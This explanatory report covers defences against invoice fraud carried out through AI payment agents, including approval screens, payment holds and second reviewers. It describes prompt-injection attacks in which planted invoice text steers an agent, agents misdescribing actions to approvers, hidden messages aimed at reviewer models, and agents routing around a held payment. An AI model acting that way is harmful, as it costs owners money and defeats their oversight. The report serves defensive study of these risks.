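Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example by hiding unfavorable terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's actions and less on the rest of the page. An owner watching an agent pay the forged £640 invoice would see nothing unexpected.

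### Giving the user the right information

Some of these failures come from the confirmation request itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

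Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person made 12 decisions, and half the requests were harmful.

| What the screen displayed | Harmful requests approved | Honest requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
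| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the result | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's original restriction and stated in one place that the attachment contained full invoice records and would go to the auditor. It made no recommendation about whether to approve. Each statement linked to the recorded steps it was based on, so the user could check it.

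Most of the improvement came from adding information. The advantage of organizing it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the plausible effect of the last screen ranged from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log to four points more. It gave no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all the requests they saw were harmful, so a business owner who sees a harmful request once a year would probably do worse.

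### Binding the approval to the action

More information in a confirmation request helps only if it is true. If the agent writes the request, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the user reads. If the approval covers a session or a type of tool, the agent may be able to use it for a different action from the one the user saw.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it, and only if it covers exactly the action that follows. They call the second condition effect binding, and it resembles the European rule that ties a payment code to one amount and one recipient.

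1. The agent proposes an action, such as a payment. Software on a separate machine, beyond the agent's control, records every detail.
2. That software writes the request from the recorded details. The agent can add an explanation, but it appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a short code calculated from the details. Changing any detail would change the code.
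4. The software carries out the recorded action once. If the agent submits different details, nothing happens.

Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten existing toolkits for running agents. They could test whether approvals were tied to a specific action in eight of them, and in four of those the action could change after the user had approved it. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. In simulations, attacks that altered or reused an approved action always succeeded when approvals weren't tied to a specific action, and never succeeded against the researchers' own system.

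The researchers also tested 15 current language models as approvers, a role that models already fill for some agents in place of a person. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read only the agent's description, and 98% when they read a request written by the trusted software. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on that description and refused it when the request listed both recipients.

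The fuller request also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless actions, compared with none when they read the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test materials contained placeholder text where a real message would be. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The study shows that the description can hide an attack from any reader, but it had no human participants, so it did not measure how many people would spot the attack in a fuller request.

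Binding guarantees only that the £640 goes to the account in the request. If that account belongs to the fraudster and the owner doesn't recognize the number, the owner can approve an accurate request and still lose the money.

### A request for the £640 payment

A useful request therefore has to display the effect, the recipient, what has changed, and where the instruction came from. For the invoice, with a few invented details, it might look like this:

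| | Typical request | Useful request | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Pay this month's invoice | Send £640 from the business account now | The recorded payment |
| Recipient | The supplier's name | Account ending 4417, whose owner's name does not match the supplier's | The recorded payment and the bank's name check |
| What changed | Not stated | The last 11 payments to this supplier went to a different account | The company's records |
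| Origin | Not stated | The new account number came from an emailed invoice | Software that tracks where data came from |

The last two rows contain the facts that would make an honest owner stop. They also reduce the work of checking, which made a big difference with the alerts Li and colleagues tested. None of the information comes from the agent's account of its actions. If the software can't establish where the number came from, the request should list the origin as unknown, because the owner could take a blank space to mean that the check found no problem.

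The experiment by Akesson and colleagues suggests adding prominent buttons to cancel or postpone the payment, and perhaps one to call the supplier on the number in the company's records. This combination is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it on people supervising a payment agent.

### How often to ask

An owner who had to approve all of the agent's roughly 600 payments a month would probably be approving them out of habit by the time a fraudulent one arrived. If the software asked only when an account was new or had changed, the owner might receive five or ten requests a month, each with a specific reason to check the payment.

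The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* similarly argues that fewer bank warnings, aimed at risky payments, could prevent customers from dismissing them automatically. Kodathala and colleagues simulated the tradeoff for agents, using an assumed rate at which each request makes the user less careful. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the agent never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The small difference between the last two depends on the assumptions. Most of the attacks that still succeeded when the agent asked selectively used actions that no longer required approval, so asking less often helps only if the software picks the right actions to ask about.

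An attacker who controls an agent can also try to tire the user by sending one request after another. In the simulations, limits on the number of requests and a lockout after several refusals reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%. The simulated user made mistakes at an assumed rate, so each extra request gave the attacker another chance.

Even a rare and well-written confirmation request may leave the owner unsure. A supplier may really have changed its bank account, and the payee's name may fail to match the name on the account for innocent reasons. The owner can find out by calling the supplier, but only if the payment can wait until someone answers.

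## What does a delay achieve?

A hold is a pause between the order to pay and the payment, which gives an owner who doubts the payment time to call the supplier. Banks in several countries now hold suspicious payments, but there is little public evidence of how much fraud this prevents. Some of the reasons holds help people don't apply to agents.

### How time helps a deceived person

Fraudsters use emotions such as fear to make people act quickly, according to the behavioral scientists in *How scammers exploit fear and urgency to target victims* (Chor, 2026). In his 2025 paper *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance*, Tyler Moore recounts how the financial columnist Charlotte Cowles took a call that seemed to come from Amazon. Less than 12 hours later, she had put $50,000 in cash in a shoebox and handed it to a stranger in a car. The caller had persuaded her not to tell anyone, including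 her husband. A one-day hold on the withdrawal would have lasted longer than the scam did and given her an evening to mention it to him.

Some victims keep paying even when they have time to reconsider. Barry Heitin, a retired lawyer, lost $740,000 in a series of transfers to a fraudster who posed as a tax official. His bank and a gold dealer both told him that the payments might be fraudulent. When his financial adviser also had doubts, the fraudsters had him move his savings to a less careful brokerage.

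A hold also keeps the money recoverable. MAS, Singapore's central bank, says in its *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that banks can't always recall a fraudulent transfer because the scammers may already have moved the money through many accounts. In an American survey, PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*, 53% of victims who told their bank recovered most or all of their money, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Victims with a good chance of recovery may be more likely to report, so the gap may overstate the effect of reporting.

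### The UK's four-day hold

Since October 30, 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had the power to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how they should use it. If an order arrives on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for suspicion and tell the customer about the delay. It then has until the end of Friday to pay or refuse.

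To hold a payment, the bank needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone other than the payer has committed fraud or acted dishonestly. This requires more than speculation but less than knowledge, and the suspicion must have an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but doesn't justify a hold by itself, because even customers with regular habits sometimes make one.

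The bank may use the time only to find out whether it should pay, by contacting the customer, the police, the receiving bank or any firm that submitted the order on the customer's behalf. It must pay as soon as it establishes that it should, even if that takes only an hour. Its notice to the customer must give the reason for the delay and ask for any information the bank needs, unless the bank comes to suspect the customer of taking part in the fraud.

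During the hold, the money stays in the customer's account and earns interest, but the customer can't spend it. If the delay causes a late fee on a credit card, the bank has to cover it. The bank doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses a good investment.

The power covers payments in sterling within the UK. Consumers, charities and very small businesses always have this protection, while larger businesses can agree with their bank to give it up.

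The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to record why they held each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually made it. It planned to collect data from firms and later consult on permanent monitoring. HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026), a June answer to a parliamentary question about how often firms had used the power to delay payments in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted, says the department "does not collect data on it". HM Treasury gave the same answer when asked whether the power was effective. The department behind the law therefore doesn't know whether it works, though firms' own records may contain the evidence.

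### Singapore's one-day hold

Singapore's seven largest retail banks introduced a more mechanical rule on October 15, 2025. The rule, described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), covers accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital payment would bring the total withdrawn over 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for a day. Suppose a customer with S$60,000 sends S$20,000 in the morning and S$15,000 in the afternoon. The first payment goes through. The second would take the total past S$30,000, so the bank rejects or holds it and every later payment.

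The banks call the 24 hours a "cognitive break". Customers who realize they are being scammed can cancel the payment during that time. Otherwise, it goes out automatically. Someone with an urgent payment can verify it with the bank, for example by phone or at a branch. Regular standing orders and bills from recognized organizations are exempt.

Customers can't approve other recipients in advance, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). Even a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank may trigger the hold, because the sending bank can't see who owns the receiving account.

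When the banks announced the rule, they said their security measures had prevented S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025. The new hold did not exist then, so the figure does not measure the hold's effect.

Scam losses fell after the hold began. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports losses of S$410.6 million for the first half of 2026, down 17.9% from a year earlier. Cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all cases. A hold on large withdrawals could produce that pattern, but the number of cases was already falling before the hold. The police mainly credit other measures, such as blocking scammers' messages and websites, prosecutions and public education.

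Most scams are also too small to trigger the rule, which applies only when withdrawals exceed S$25,000 in a day. The median loss was S$1,350.

By contrast, losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as suppliers or colleagues, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. The hold covers only personal accounts, so this increase isn't evidence against it, but Singapore's figures also don't show whether a hold would reduce losses from forged invoices.

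AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) reports a larger claim by Singapore's police, who worked with four banks to send text alerts to more than 15,000 customers in September and October 2026. The police say the operation disrupted more than 900 scam attempts and prevented losses of over S$35 million, which is an estimate of what victims would otherwise have sent. Because the alerts gave people new information, the operation is better evidence for contacting victims than for delay.

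Some victims need a delay of far more than a day. Singapore's police can restrict the bank account of a person who seems determined to pay a scammer. By mid-February 2026 they had issued 12 such orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Police had extended two of the orders five times, the legal maximum, and had lifted only one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk.

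### What happened when Korean exchanges dropped their delay

The clearest outcome data come from South Korea, where several cryptocurrency exchanges removed a withdrawal delay and later restored it. Phone scammers often convert stolen money into cryptocurrency and send it out of the exchange. From 2019, exchanges voluntarily delayed withdrawals, and new customers had to wait 72 hours after depositing Korean won.

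Three exchanges dropped the delay in the second half of 2024, partly to reduce inconvenience. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System* gives the monthly average number of times banks suspended payments from linked accounts over suspected fraud.

| Exchange | Dropped the delay in | Monthly suspensions before | Monthly suspensions after |
|---|---|---|---|
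| Korbit | July 2024 | 0 | 29 |
| Bithumb | September 2024 | 13 | 402 |
| Coinone | October 2024 | 3 | 83 |

At Bithumb, the monthly value rose from 26 million won to about 1 billion won. General growth in fraud is unlikely to explain this more than thirtyfold increase. *49,012 Cases Last Year, Up 47% from 2021* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) gives a wider count of suspensions, which rose by only 47% over three years. The three exchanges also dropped the delay in different months, which makes a coincidence less likely.

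But there was no comparison group, and suspensions measure only detected fraud. Some of the rise may also be fraud that moved from other routes. The data are good evidence that criminals avoid a delay when they can, but they don't show how much a delay at every exchange would reduce people's losses.

That test may now be possible. DAXA (2025), the exchanges' joint body, announced that every exchange that trades in won would apply a standard delay from June 24, 2025. Customers can't withdraw any cryptocurrency for 72 hours after their first deposit. After each later deposit, they must wait 24 hours before withdrawing that amount.

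This delay applies after the money arrives, and it works if anyone reports the fraud before the criminal can withdraw. It doesn't depend on the victim having second thoughts before paying, so it could protect an agent's owner as well as it protects someone who pays directly, provided the owner discovers the fraud in time.

### Limits a customer cannot lift

A bank's hold usually begins after a fraudster has persuaded the customer, who may then argue with the bank or lie to it. Moore proposes that customers set up their own protection in advance, perhaps when they open an account.

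1. The customer chooses an amount above which extra checks apply. Moore suggests a default of $10,000 or $15,000.
2. The customer names at least one trusted contact. The bank tells this person about any larger payment, or, in a stricter version, needs the contact's approval.
3. The bank delays the payment for 24 hours, or for up to 30 days unless a contact confirms that it is legitimate.
4. The customer can't change these settings while a large payment is waiting. Changes made at other times take effect only after a delay.

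The last rule is essential, because a fraudster who can persuade someone to send $50,000 can also persuade them to switch off a warning. When Moore presented the idea at a security workshop, Kamil Malinka said that Czech police often meet victims who still want to complete a payment after the police or the bank has told them about the fraud.

South Korea already has a milder version. The Asia Business Daily's *New Voice Phishing Scams on the Rise* describes a service that delays a customer's transfers by at least three hours and lets the customer cancel until 30 minutes before the money goes out.

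The first objection at the workshop was about emergencies. Susan Landau had once needed to move a large sum at short notice, and one of the relatives she might have named as a contact was traveling in Patagonia. Moore agreed that the proposal was still "very far from usable". Naming several contacts would help, and he suggested that companies could act as contacts for a fee, much as trust companies act as trustees. A company could answer at any hour and would know more about scams than most relatives.

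Kyle Beadle and Kieron Ivy Turk raised a more serious problem. An abusive partner could force a victim to name them as the trusted contact, then block the money the victim needs to leave. Moore replied that a high threshold would leave routine and immediate needs unaffected. That helps someone who needs $2,000 for a hotel and a train ticket, but not someone who needs to move $20,000 out of the abuser's reach. Other participants suggested choosing at random from several contacts who don't know each other's identities, so that an abuser couldn't be sure of controlling the decision.

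A high threshold also allows some fraud, since a criminal can ask for many payments just below it. Moore counts forcing the criminal to do this as a partial success, because it slows the theft and gives the bank more chances to notice. He has not tested the scheme, and he acknowledges that banks hold most of the data needed to compare its costs and benefits.

Moore designed the scheme for individuals, and lists business email compromise among the frauds it is unlikely to stop. But setting rules in advance suits an agent better than a person, because the agent's owner is not restricting their own later decisions. The owner is also the obvious trusted contact, and a fraudster can deceive the agent without ever speaking to the owner. The objection about emergencies is weaker too, because the owner can release an urgent payment personally. To catch a £640 invoice, the delay would need a threshold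 far below $10,000, or a trigger other than the amount, such as a change of bank account.

### Holding the invoice agent's payment

If the software holds the £640 payment overnight and then asks the agent to reconsider, the agent will probably make the same decision. It reads the same invoice with the same instructions, and it has had no panic to get over and hasn't talked to anyone in the meantime.

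A model's answers vary between runs, so a second reading may sometimes help. Suppose an agent pays 1% of forged invoices. If every forgery has a 1% chance of success each time the agent reads it, a second reading will stop 99% of those that got past the first. But if one forgery in 100 is worded so well that it always works, and the others never do, a second reading will stop none. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attacks succeeded much less often than independent ones would have, which suggests that real attacks are some way toward the second case.

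A hold therefore needs new information or a new reviewer.

| What happens during the hold | Does it expose the fraud? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoice again | Probably not |
| The owner learns that the account has changed | Perhaps, if the owner looks into it |
| Someone calls the supplier on a known number and checks the account | Yes |
| Another victim reports the receiving account | Yes, if the report reaches the payer's bank in time |
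| The supplier asks why it hasn't received its money | Yes, but usually after the hold has ended |

Many businesses discover the fraud in the way shown in the last row. The Singapore Police Force reports that victims of forged invoices typically find out when the real supplier sends a late payment notice or when they check with the supplier. A four-day hold will usually end before such a notice arrives.

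Reports from other victims may come sooner, because a mule account often receives several payments. In a Singaporean trial, police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for each account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. If a payment is still on hold when its destination account is added to such a list, the bank can easily stop it.

The bank's notice also has to reach the owner, not just the agent. Under the UK rules, the bank tells the payer about the hold and may ask for information. If that message goes to the mailbox the agent manages, the agent may rely on the same forged invoice that deceived it and confirm that the payment is genuine. A notice sent to the owner's phone avoids this, as long as the agent can't read or answer it.

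An agent might also get around a hold without further prompting from the fraudster. Yang and colleagues found that some models turn to more powerful tools after a temporary failure. An agent with two ways to pay could similarly treat a held payment as a failed one and send it again by the other route. Some agents may pay through a separate firm that submits orders to the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority considered requiring banks to tell such firms about a hold but decided against it for now, so the agent's software may not learn why the money hasn't moved. The hold should cover every payment tool, and the tools should report "held" separately from "failed".

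An owner can do all of this without the bank's legal power, because the owner's software can hold a payment before sending the order. The owner doesn't have to prove suspicion, and the four-day limit doesn't apply. Invoices suit this well, since many aren't due for weeks. Holding a bill for three days doesn't hurt the supplier if the agent still pays it by the due date. A fraudster can try to avoid the hold by marking the invoice as overdue, but the owner can apply the hold to every changed account regardless of the due date.

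The fraudster can also wait out a delay, but keeping a frightened person convinced for three days takes repeated calls, and each call gives the victim a chance to notice something wrong. Waiting is easier when the target is an AI agent, because a forged invoice in its mailbox needs no further attention from the fraudster.

### When a hold is worth its cost

Holding a payment is worthwhile if the fraud it prevents is worth more than the trouble it causes. Let *q* be the share of held payments that are fraudulent, *L* the loss from a fraudulent payment, and *d* the chance that someone discovers the fraud during the hold and stops it. The average benefit of each hold is

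*q* × *L* × *d*

If *c* is the average cost of holding an honest payment, the hold is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

Suppose one in 100 held payments is fraudulent, £1,000 is at stake, and the chance of discovering the fraud is 40%. Each hold then saves an average of 0.01 × £1,000 × 0.4 = £4. Over 100 holds, the business expects to save £400, so it comes out ahead if holding the 99 honest payments costs less than about £4.04 each.

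The loss should exclude money the business would have recovered anyway. If it would have recovered 16%, about the recovery rate for reimbursable UK losses, the benefit falls to £3.36.

The other invented cases below change one or two of the numbers.

| Policy | Fraud share | Loss | Chance of discovery | Benefit per hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 100 | £1,000 | 40% | £4.00 |
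| Same policy, £640 invoices | 1 in 100 | £640 | 40% | £2.56 |
| Only the agent looks again | 1 in 100 | £1,000 | 2% | £0.20 |
| Hold every payment | 1 in 10,000 | £1,000 | 40% | £0.04 |
| Hold only the most suspicious payments | 1 in 20 | £1,000 | 40% | £20.00 |

If checking a payment takes an employee ten minutes at £15 an hour, each hold costs £2.50, not counting inconvenience to the supplier. That is affordable in the starting example but barely so for the £640 invoices. Holding all 600 of the agent's monthly payments would cost £1,500 in staff time to prevent an expected £24 of fraud.

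A fraud share of one in 100 is plausible for payments that already look suspicious. In the Singaporean operation, police disrupted about six scam attempts for every 100 customers they alerted. For payments abandoned after failed name checks in Australia, the known fraud share was just under 2%. Both figures are far above the fraud rate for all payments, though neither measures *q* directly.

A delay that costs little on average can still cost one person a lot. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports that a New Zealand customer wanted to send $500,000 to buy gold. The bank stopped the payment to check for fraud, and the customer said he then had to pay more because the exchange rate had moved. The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to wait. If the amount were in pounds, a 1% move would cost £5,000, equal to the benefit of 1,250 holds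 in the starting example. Large payments also put more money at risk from fraud, so banks should check them quickly rather than exempt them.

The same formula helps set the length of a hold. If one day gives a 40% chance of discovery and four days give 50%, the three extra days add £1 of benefit per hold, so they are worthwhile only if they cost an honest payee less than about £1. A phone call that raises the chance of discovery to 80% on the first day adds £4, more than the £2.50 it costs in staff time. The 40% is a guess, because the figures from the UK, Singapore and South Korea don't include the share of held frauds that someone discovers before release. The true share depends mostly on who checks the payment and what they can find out.

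## When does a second party catch what the first missed?

A hold works best when someone other than the deceived payer uses the time to check the payment. Many organizations require such a check because they assume a reviewer will notice what the first person missed. The best evidence that this can work comes from American laws that let financial advisers step in when someone seems to be exploiting an older client. In companies' accounts departments, second approvers often miss the fraud because they look at the same forged documents as the first approver.

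### Laws that let advisers intervene

Until recently, an American financial adviser who suspected that a client's nephew was emptying the client's account could do little. Firms had to report suspicious withdrawals to the US Treasury, but a report rarely brought the money back, and privacy laws made it hard to call another relative. In 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association, a body of state and provincial regulators, approved a model law, the Model Act. It let advisers and brokers raise their concerns with a trusted contact and delay a withdrawal for 15 to 25 days while the firm investigated. It didn't require them to do either, or reward them for it.

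By the end of 2020, 30 states had adopted similar laws at different times. *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2023) used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect. Its main data were reports of suspected elder financial exploitation that firms had sent to the Treasury. A 2022 manuscript of the study covers 3,139 counties monthly from 2014 to 2020.

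Comparing each state before and after its law would be misleading, because reports were rising across the country. The researchers therefore used a method called staggered difference-in-differences:

1. Measure how much monthly reports changed in a state's counties after its law took effect.
2. Measure the change over the same months in counties whose states had no such law.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

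Suppose reports rise from 1.0 to 1.6 a month in counties with a new law, and from 1.0 to 1.8 in the others. The law's estimated effect is 0.2 fewer reports a month, even though reports rose in both groups. Because the laws took effect on many dates, a single national event is unlikely to explain the result.

The method assumes that reports in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. No one can test that directly, but Carlin and colleagues found that the trends were similar before the laws, and that a state's earlier rate of abuse did not predict when it adopted one.

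The published study found about 15% fewer reports, relative to the average, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*. Umar explained in Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases* that this means reports grew more slowly than in states without the law. The 2022 manuscript gives a similar figure of 0.186 fewer reports per county per month, against an average of 1.3. The effect grew from 9% of the average in the first year to 23% in the second, as firms trained their staff and set up procedures. An earlier draft, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), put the fall at only 4% to 6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

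The laws had a stronger effect where older people were more isolated. The researchers measured isolation by how likely two people in a county were to be Facebook friends, and by the number of religious congregations per person. This is probably because neighbors in a close community may already notice that something is wrong, so an adviser adds less.

The effect was also larger in counties with more investment advisers, but the number of brokers who were not also advisers made no clear difference. Advisers tend to know a client's plans and habits, while brokers often handle single transactions, so the pattern suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of the client matters. However, counties with many advisers usually have many brokers too, which makes their effects hard to separate.

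The study can't separate the effects of the delay and the phone call. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that contacting a trusted person resolved nine out of ten cases.

### What reported cases leave out

Reports can fall even if abuse doesn't. If an adviser calls a client's daughter and learns that a large withdrawal will pay for a new roof, the adviser no longer has anything to report, but the call hasn't prevented a crime. An adviser who stops a real theft early may also keep it out of the data, because firms only have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more.

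To check for this, Carlin and colleagues examined crimes reported to the FBI by local police in which the victim lost money. They compared victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. After a state adopted the law, crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% of the average in the first year and 7.2% in the second. The fall was larger for crimes with losses above about $700, where an adviser is more likely to have handled the transaction.

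This is good evidence that some of the fall was real, although it is smaller than the fall in reports. The agencies that contributed police data in 2013 covered only about a third of the US population, and victims who tell nobody appear in neither set of figures. The 2020 draft cites an estimate that 43 cases of elder abuse stay hidden for every one that comes to light.

The study also provides better evidence about theft by relatives and caregivers than about fraud by strangers, such as forged invoices. After the laws, reports fell from banks and securities firms, which mostly report theft by relatives and caregivers, but not from money transfer businesses, which mostly report overseas scams. Money transfer businesses rarely employ advisers, so there was little reason to expect the laws to affect them.

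### Why banks with the power to stop a payment may not use it

About half of US states also let banks hold suspicious transactions by older or vulnerable customers. The American Bankers Association Foundation's *State ‘Hold’ Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention* reports on a survey of 158 banks in September and October 2024. Only half of the banks in states with such a law had used it.

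Of the 42 banks that had used the law, 43% said it had been useful in preventing exploitation, and a third said it was too early to tell. These are opinions from a small group, and the survey didn't measure losses. About 40% had used the law only rarely. More than half wanted longer holds, because an investigation can take longer than the legal limit on holds.

Stopping a payment can cause trouble for a bank. Of the banks that had used a state hold law, 45% reported negative reactions from customers, and 17% said customers had closed accounts. Some customers were grateful once they understood what had happened. Banks also worry about lawsuits, and about 40% of those in states with hold laws were not confident that the law protected them well enough. Reviewers have a reason to approve every payment if they expect trouble for stopping an honest one but none for letting a fraudulent one through.

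### How companies check invoices

Companies protect themselves against false invoices mainly with three controls:

- **Separated duties.** The employee who can change a supplier's bank details is not the one who pays the supplier.
- **Two approvers.** A second employee has to approve a payment, often only above a certain amount.
- **Call-backs.** Before new bank details take effect, someone calls the supplier on a number from the company's own records.

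Separated duties work well against a dishonest employee, who would need an accomplice. They are weaker against an outsider who deceives honest employees, because one convincing document can fool every employee who checks it. A call-back helps because it adds information that isn't in the document.

UK businesses lost £28.0 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, out of a total of £41.3 million, according to UK Finance. The average loss was about £23,000 per business case, and businesses got back only 38% of the money. In the United States, the FBI puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for the same year. Covington's *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018) describes nine large public companies that together lost about $100 million to email scams.

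There is much less evidence on how well the controls work. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate finance staff, surveys its members about them each year. In its survey of 465 professionals (AFP, 2026), 94% of organizations used call-backs, and the same share required a senior manager to approve payments above a threshold. Of the eight measures listed, respondents most often rated call-backs "very effective" (63%, compared with 52% for senior approval).

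That ranking makes sense, since a senior manager usually sees the same invoice as the clerk. But the ratings are based on what finance staff believe. Nobody compared losses at companies with and without call-backs, which would be difficult because so few companies go without them.

Many companies also have a rule that their staff don't follow. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes employees who skipped the call-back or confirmed new bank details by replying to the email that requested the change. One organization made three payments totaling $150,000 after what looked like a routine request from a trusted supplier, and recovered $915.

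In another case in the AFP survey, a fraudster posing as a client emailed new bank details. The accounts team called to confirm them but used the phone number in the email, so they presumably reached the fraudster. The company avoided a loss only by luck. Its system failed to save the new details properly, so the first payment went to the right account. When the fraudster complained, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires.

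### Baltimore's $1.5 million

Several people can approve a fraud without any of them checking the false claim behind it, as happened in Baltimore. In December 2024 a fraudster submitted a fake contact form for one of the city's contractors, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*.

An employee in the accounts department accepted the form without verifying the name and email address on it. The same employee then accepted a fraudulent voided check (a canceled check that shows an account's details) as proof of the contractor's new bank account. Baltimore Brew's *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (2025) reports that a second employee approved another change to the account and later told investigators they did not recall looking at the check. The city sent the fraudster $1.52 million and recovered $721,236.

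City officials disagreed about who was at fault. The inspector general found that employees had missed clues and failed to verify the changes. The deputy comptroller told The Baltimore Banner that they had broken no city policy, because the fraudster had submitted all the required documents. Both accounts can be true, since forged documents can satisfy a policy that requires only documents.

The receiving bank flagged the payment because the name on the account did not match the contractor's. The bank knew who owned the account, while Baltimore's staff knew only what the fraudster had told them, so the bank didn't need to be better than they were at spotting forgeries.

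### When two reviewers are better than one

Suppose a company receives 1,000 forged invoices, and the first reviewer misses 10% of them, or 100. A second reviewer, who also misses 10%, then examines those 100.

If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second misses ten of the 100 forgeries the first missed, and 1% of all the forgeries get through. But the invoices that fooled the first reviewer are probably the most convincing ones, and the second reviewer may be reading the same pages. If the second reviewer repeats 80% of the first's mistakes, 80 forgeries get through, or 8%. At £640 each, the company loses £6,400 in the first case and £51,200 in the second.

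Noticing a fraud also does no good unless the reviewer stops it. Let *m* be the share of forgeries the first reviewer misses, *r* the share of those that the second also misses, and *s* the chance that the second reviewer stops a payment after noticing a problem. The share that gets through is

*m* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)]

| Second reviewer | *r* | *s* | Forgeries that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
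| Independent, always acts | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| Independent, acts half the time | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Repeats most misses, always acts | 80% | 100% | 8% |
| Repeats most misses, acts half the time | 80% | 50% | 9% |
| Cannot stop the payment | Any | 0% | 10% |

For a check to be useful, the reviewer therefore needs separate information, which lowers *r*, as well as the power to stop the payment and a reason to use it. If either the power or the reason is missing, *s* is low. The Model Act gave advisers the power and, through the trusted contact, a source of information. The bank survey suggests that a reason to act is harder to supply by law.

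Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If 80 of the 1,000 forgeries would fool anyone who has only the invoice, ten reviewers who see only the invoice will still miss those 80.

A second reviewer can even make things worse if the first becomes less careful. With *r* at 80%, if the first reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to above 12.5%, the pair will let through more than one careful reviewer would alone. An approver who is tired of approving things, or who assumes a colleague has already checked the documents, could easily become that much less careful.

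### A second model for the invoice agent

The owner of the invoice agent could have another AI model approve each payment. This is cheap, and the model can review all 600 monthly payments without the fatigue that affects human approvers. How much it helps depends mostly on what information the second model receives.

| Second reviewer | New information | Would it catch the £640 fraud? |
|---|---|---|
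| Another copy of the same model, reading the invoice | None | Probably not |
| A different model, reading the invoice | None, but it may react differently to the hidden text | Sometimes |
| A model that sees the company's records and the bank's name check, but not the invoice | The supplier's usual account and the mismatched name | Very probably |
| An employee who calls the supplier on a known number | The supplier's own answer | Yes |

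If the reviewer is another copy of the agent's model, it has the same training and reads the same words, so it is likely to repeat many of the agent's mistakes. The hidden text can also include a message meant for the reviewer, such as a false statement that the owner has already approved the new account. A model from a different developer may resist wording that fooled the agent, but neither model can tell from the invoice alone whether the account number is right.

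A reviewer that never sees the invoice can't obey text hidden in it. It can still compare the new account with the one the supplier has used before and consider the result of the name check. Ordinary software could do much of this with a fixed rule. A model is more useful when the result is unclear, such as when the account is in the name of the supplier's parent company, because a rule would have to refuse all such payments or accept them all.

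The tests by Kodathala and colleagues support giving the reviewer separate information. Suppose an agent accepts 10% of forged invoices, and a second model catches the same share of those as the models in the tests did. Working from the agent's description, it would catch 30% of them, so 7% of all forgeries would get through. With a record written by trusted software, it would catch 98%, and 0.2% of all forgeries would get through. The 0.2% figure is optimistic for invoices, because an accurate record of the payment still doesn't show who owns the account.

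Extra information helps only if it bears on the fraud. Ghosh's model judge, for example, had no information that could expose the fake bridge. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code was easier to do because a destructive command, unlike a payment to the wrong account, often looks dangerous by itself.

### One model supervising another's shop

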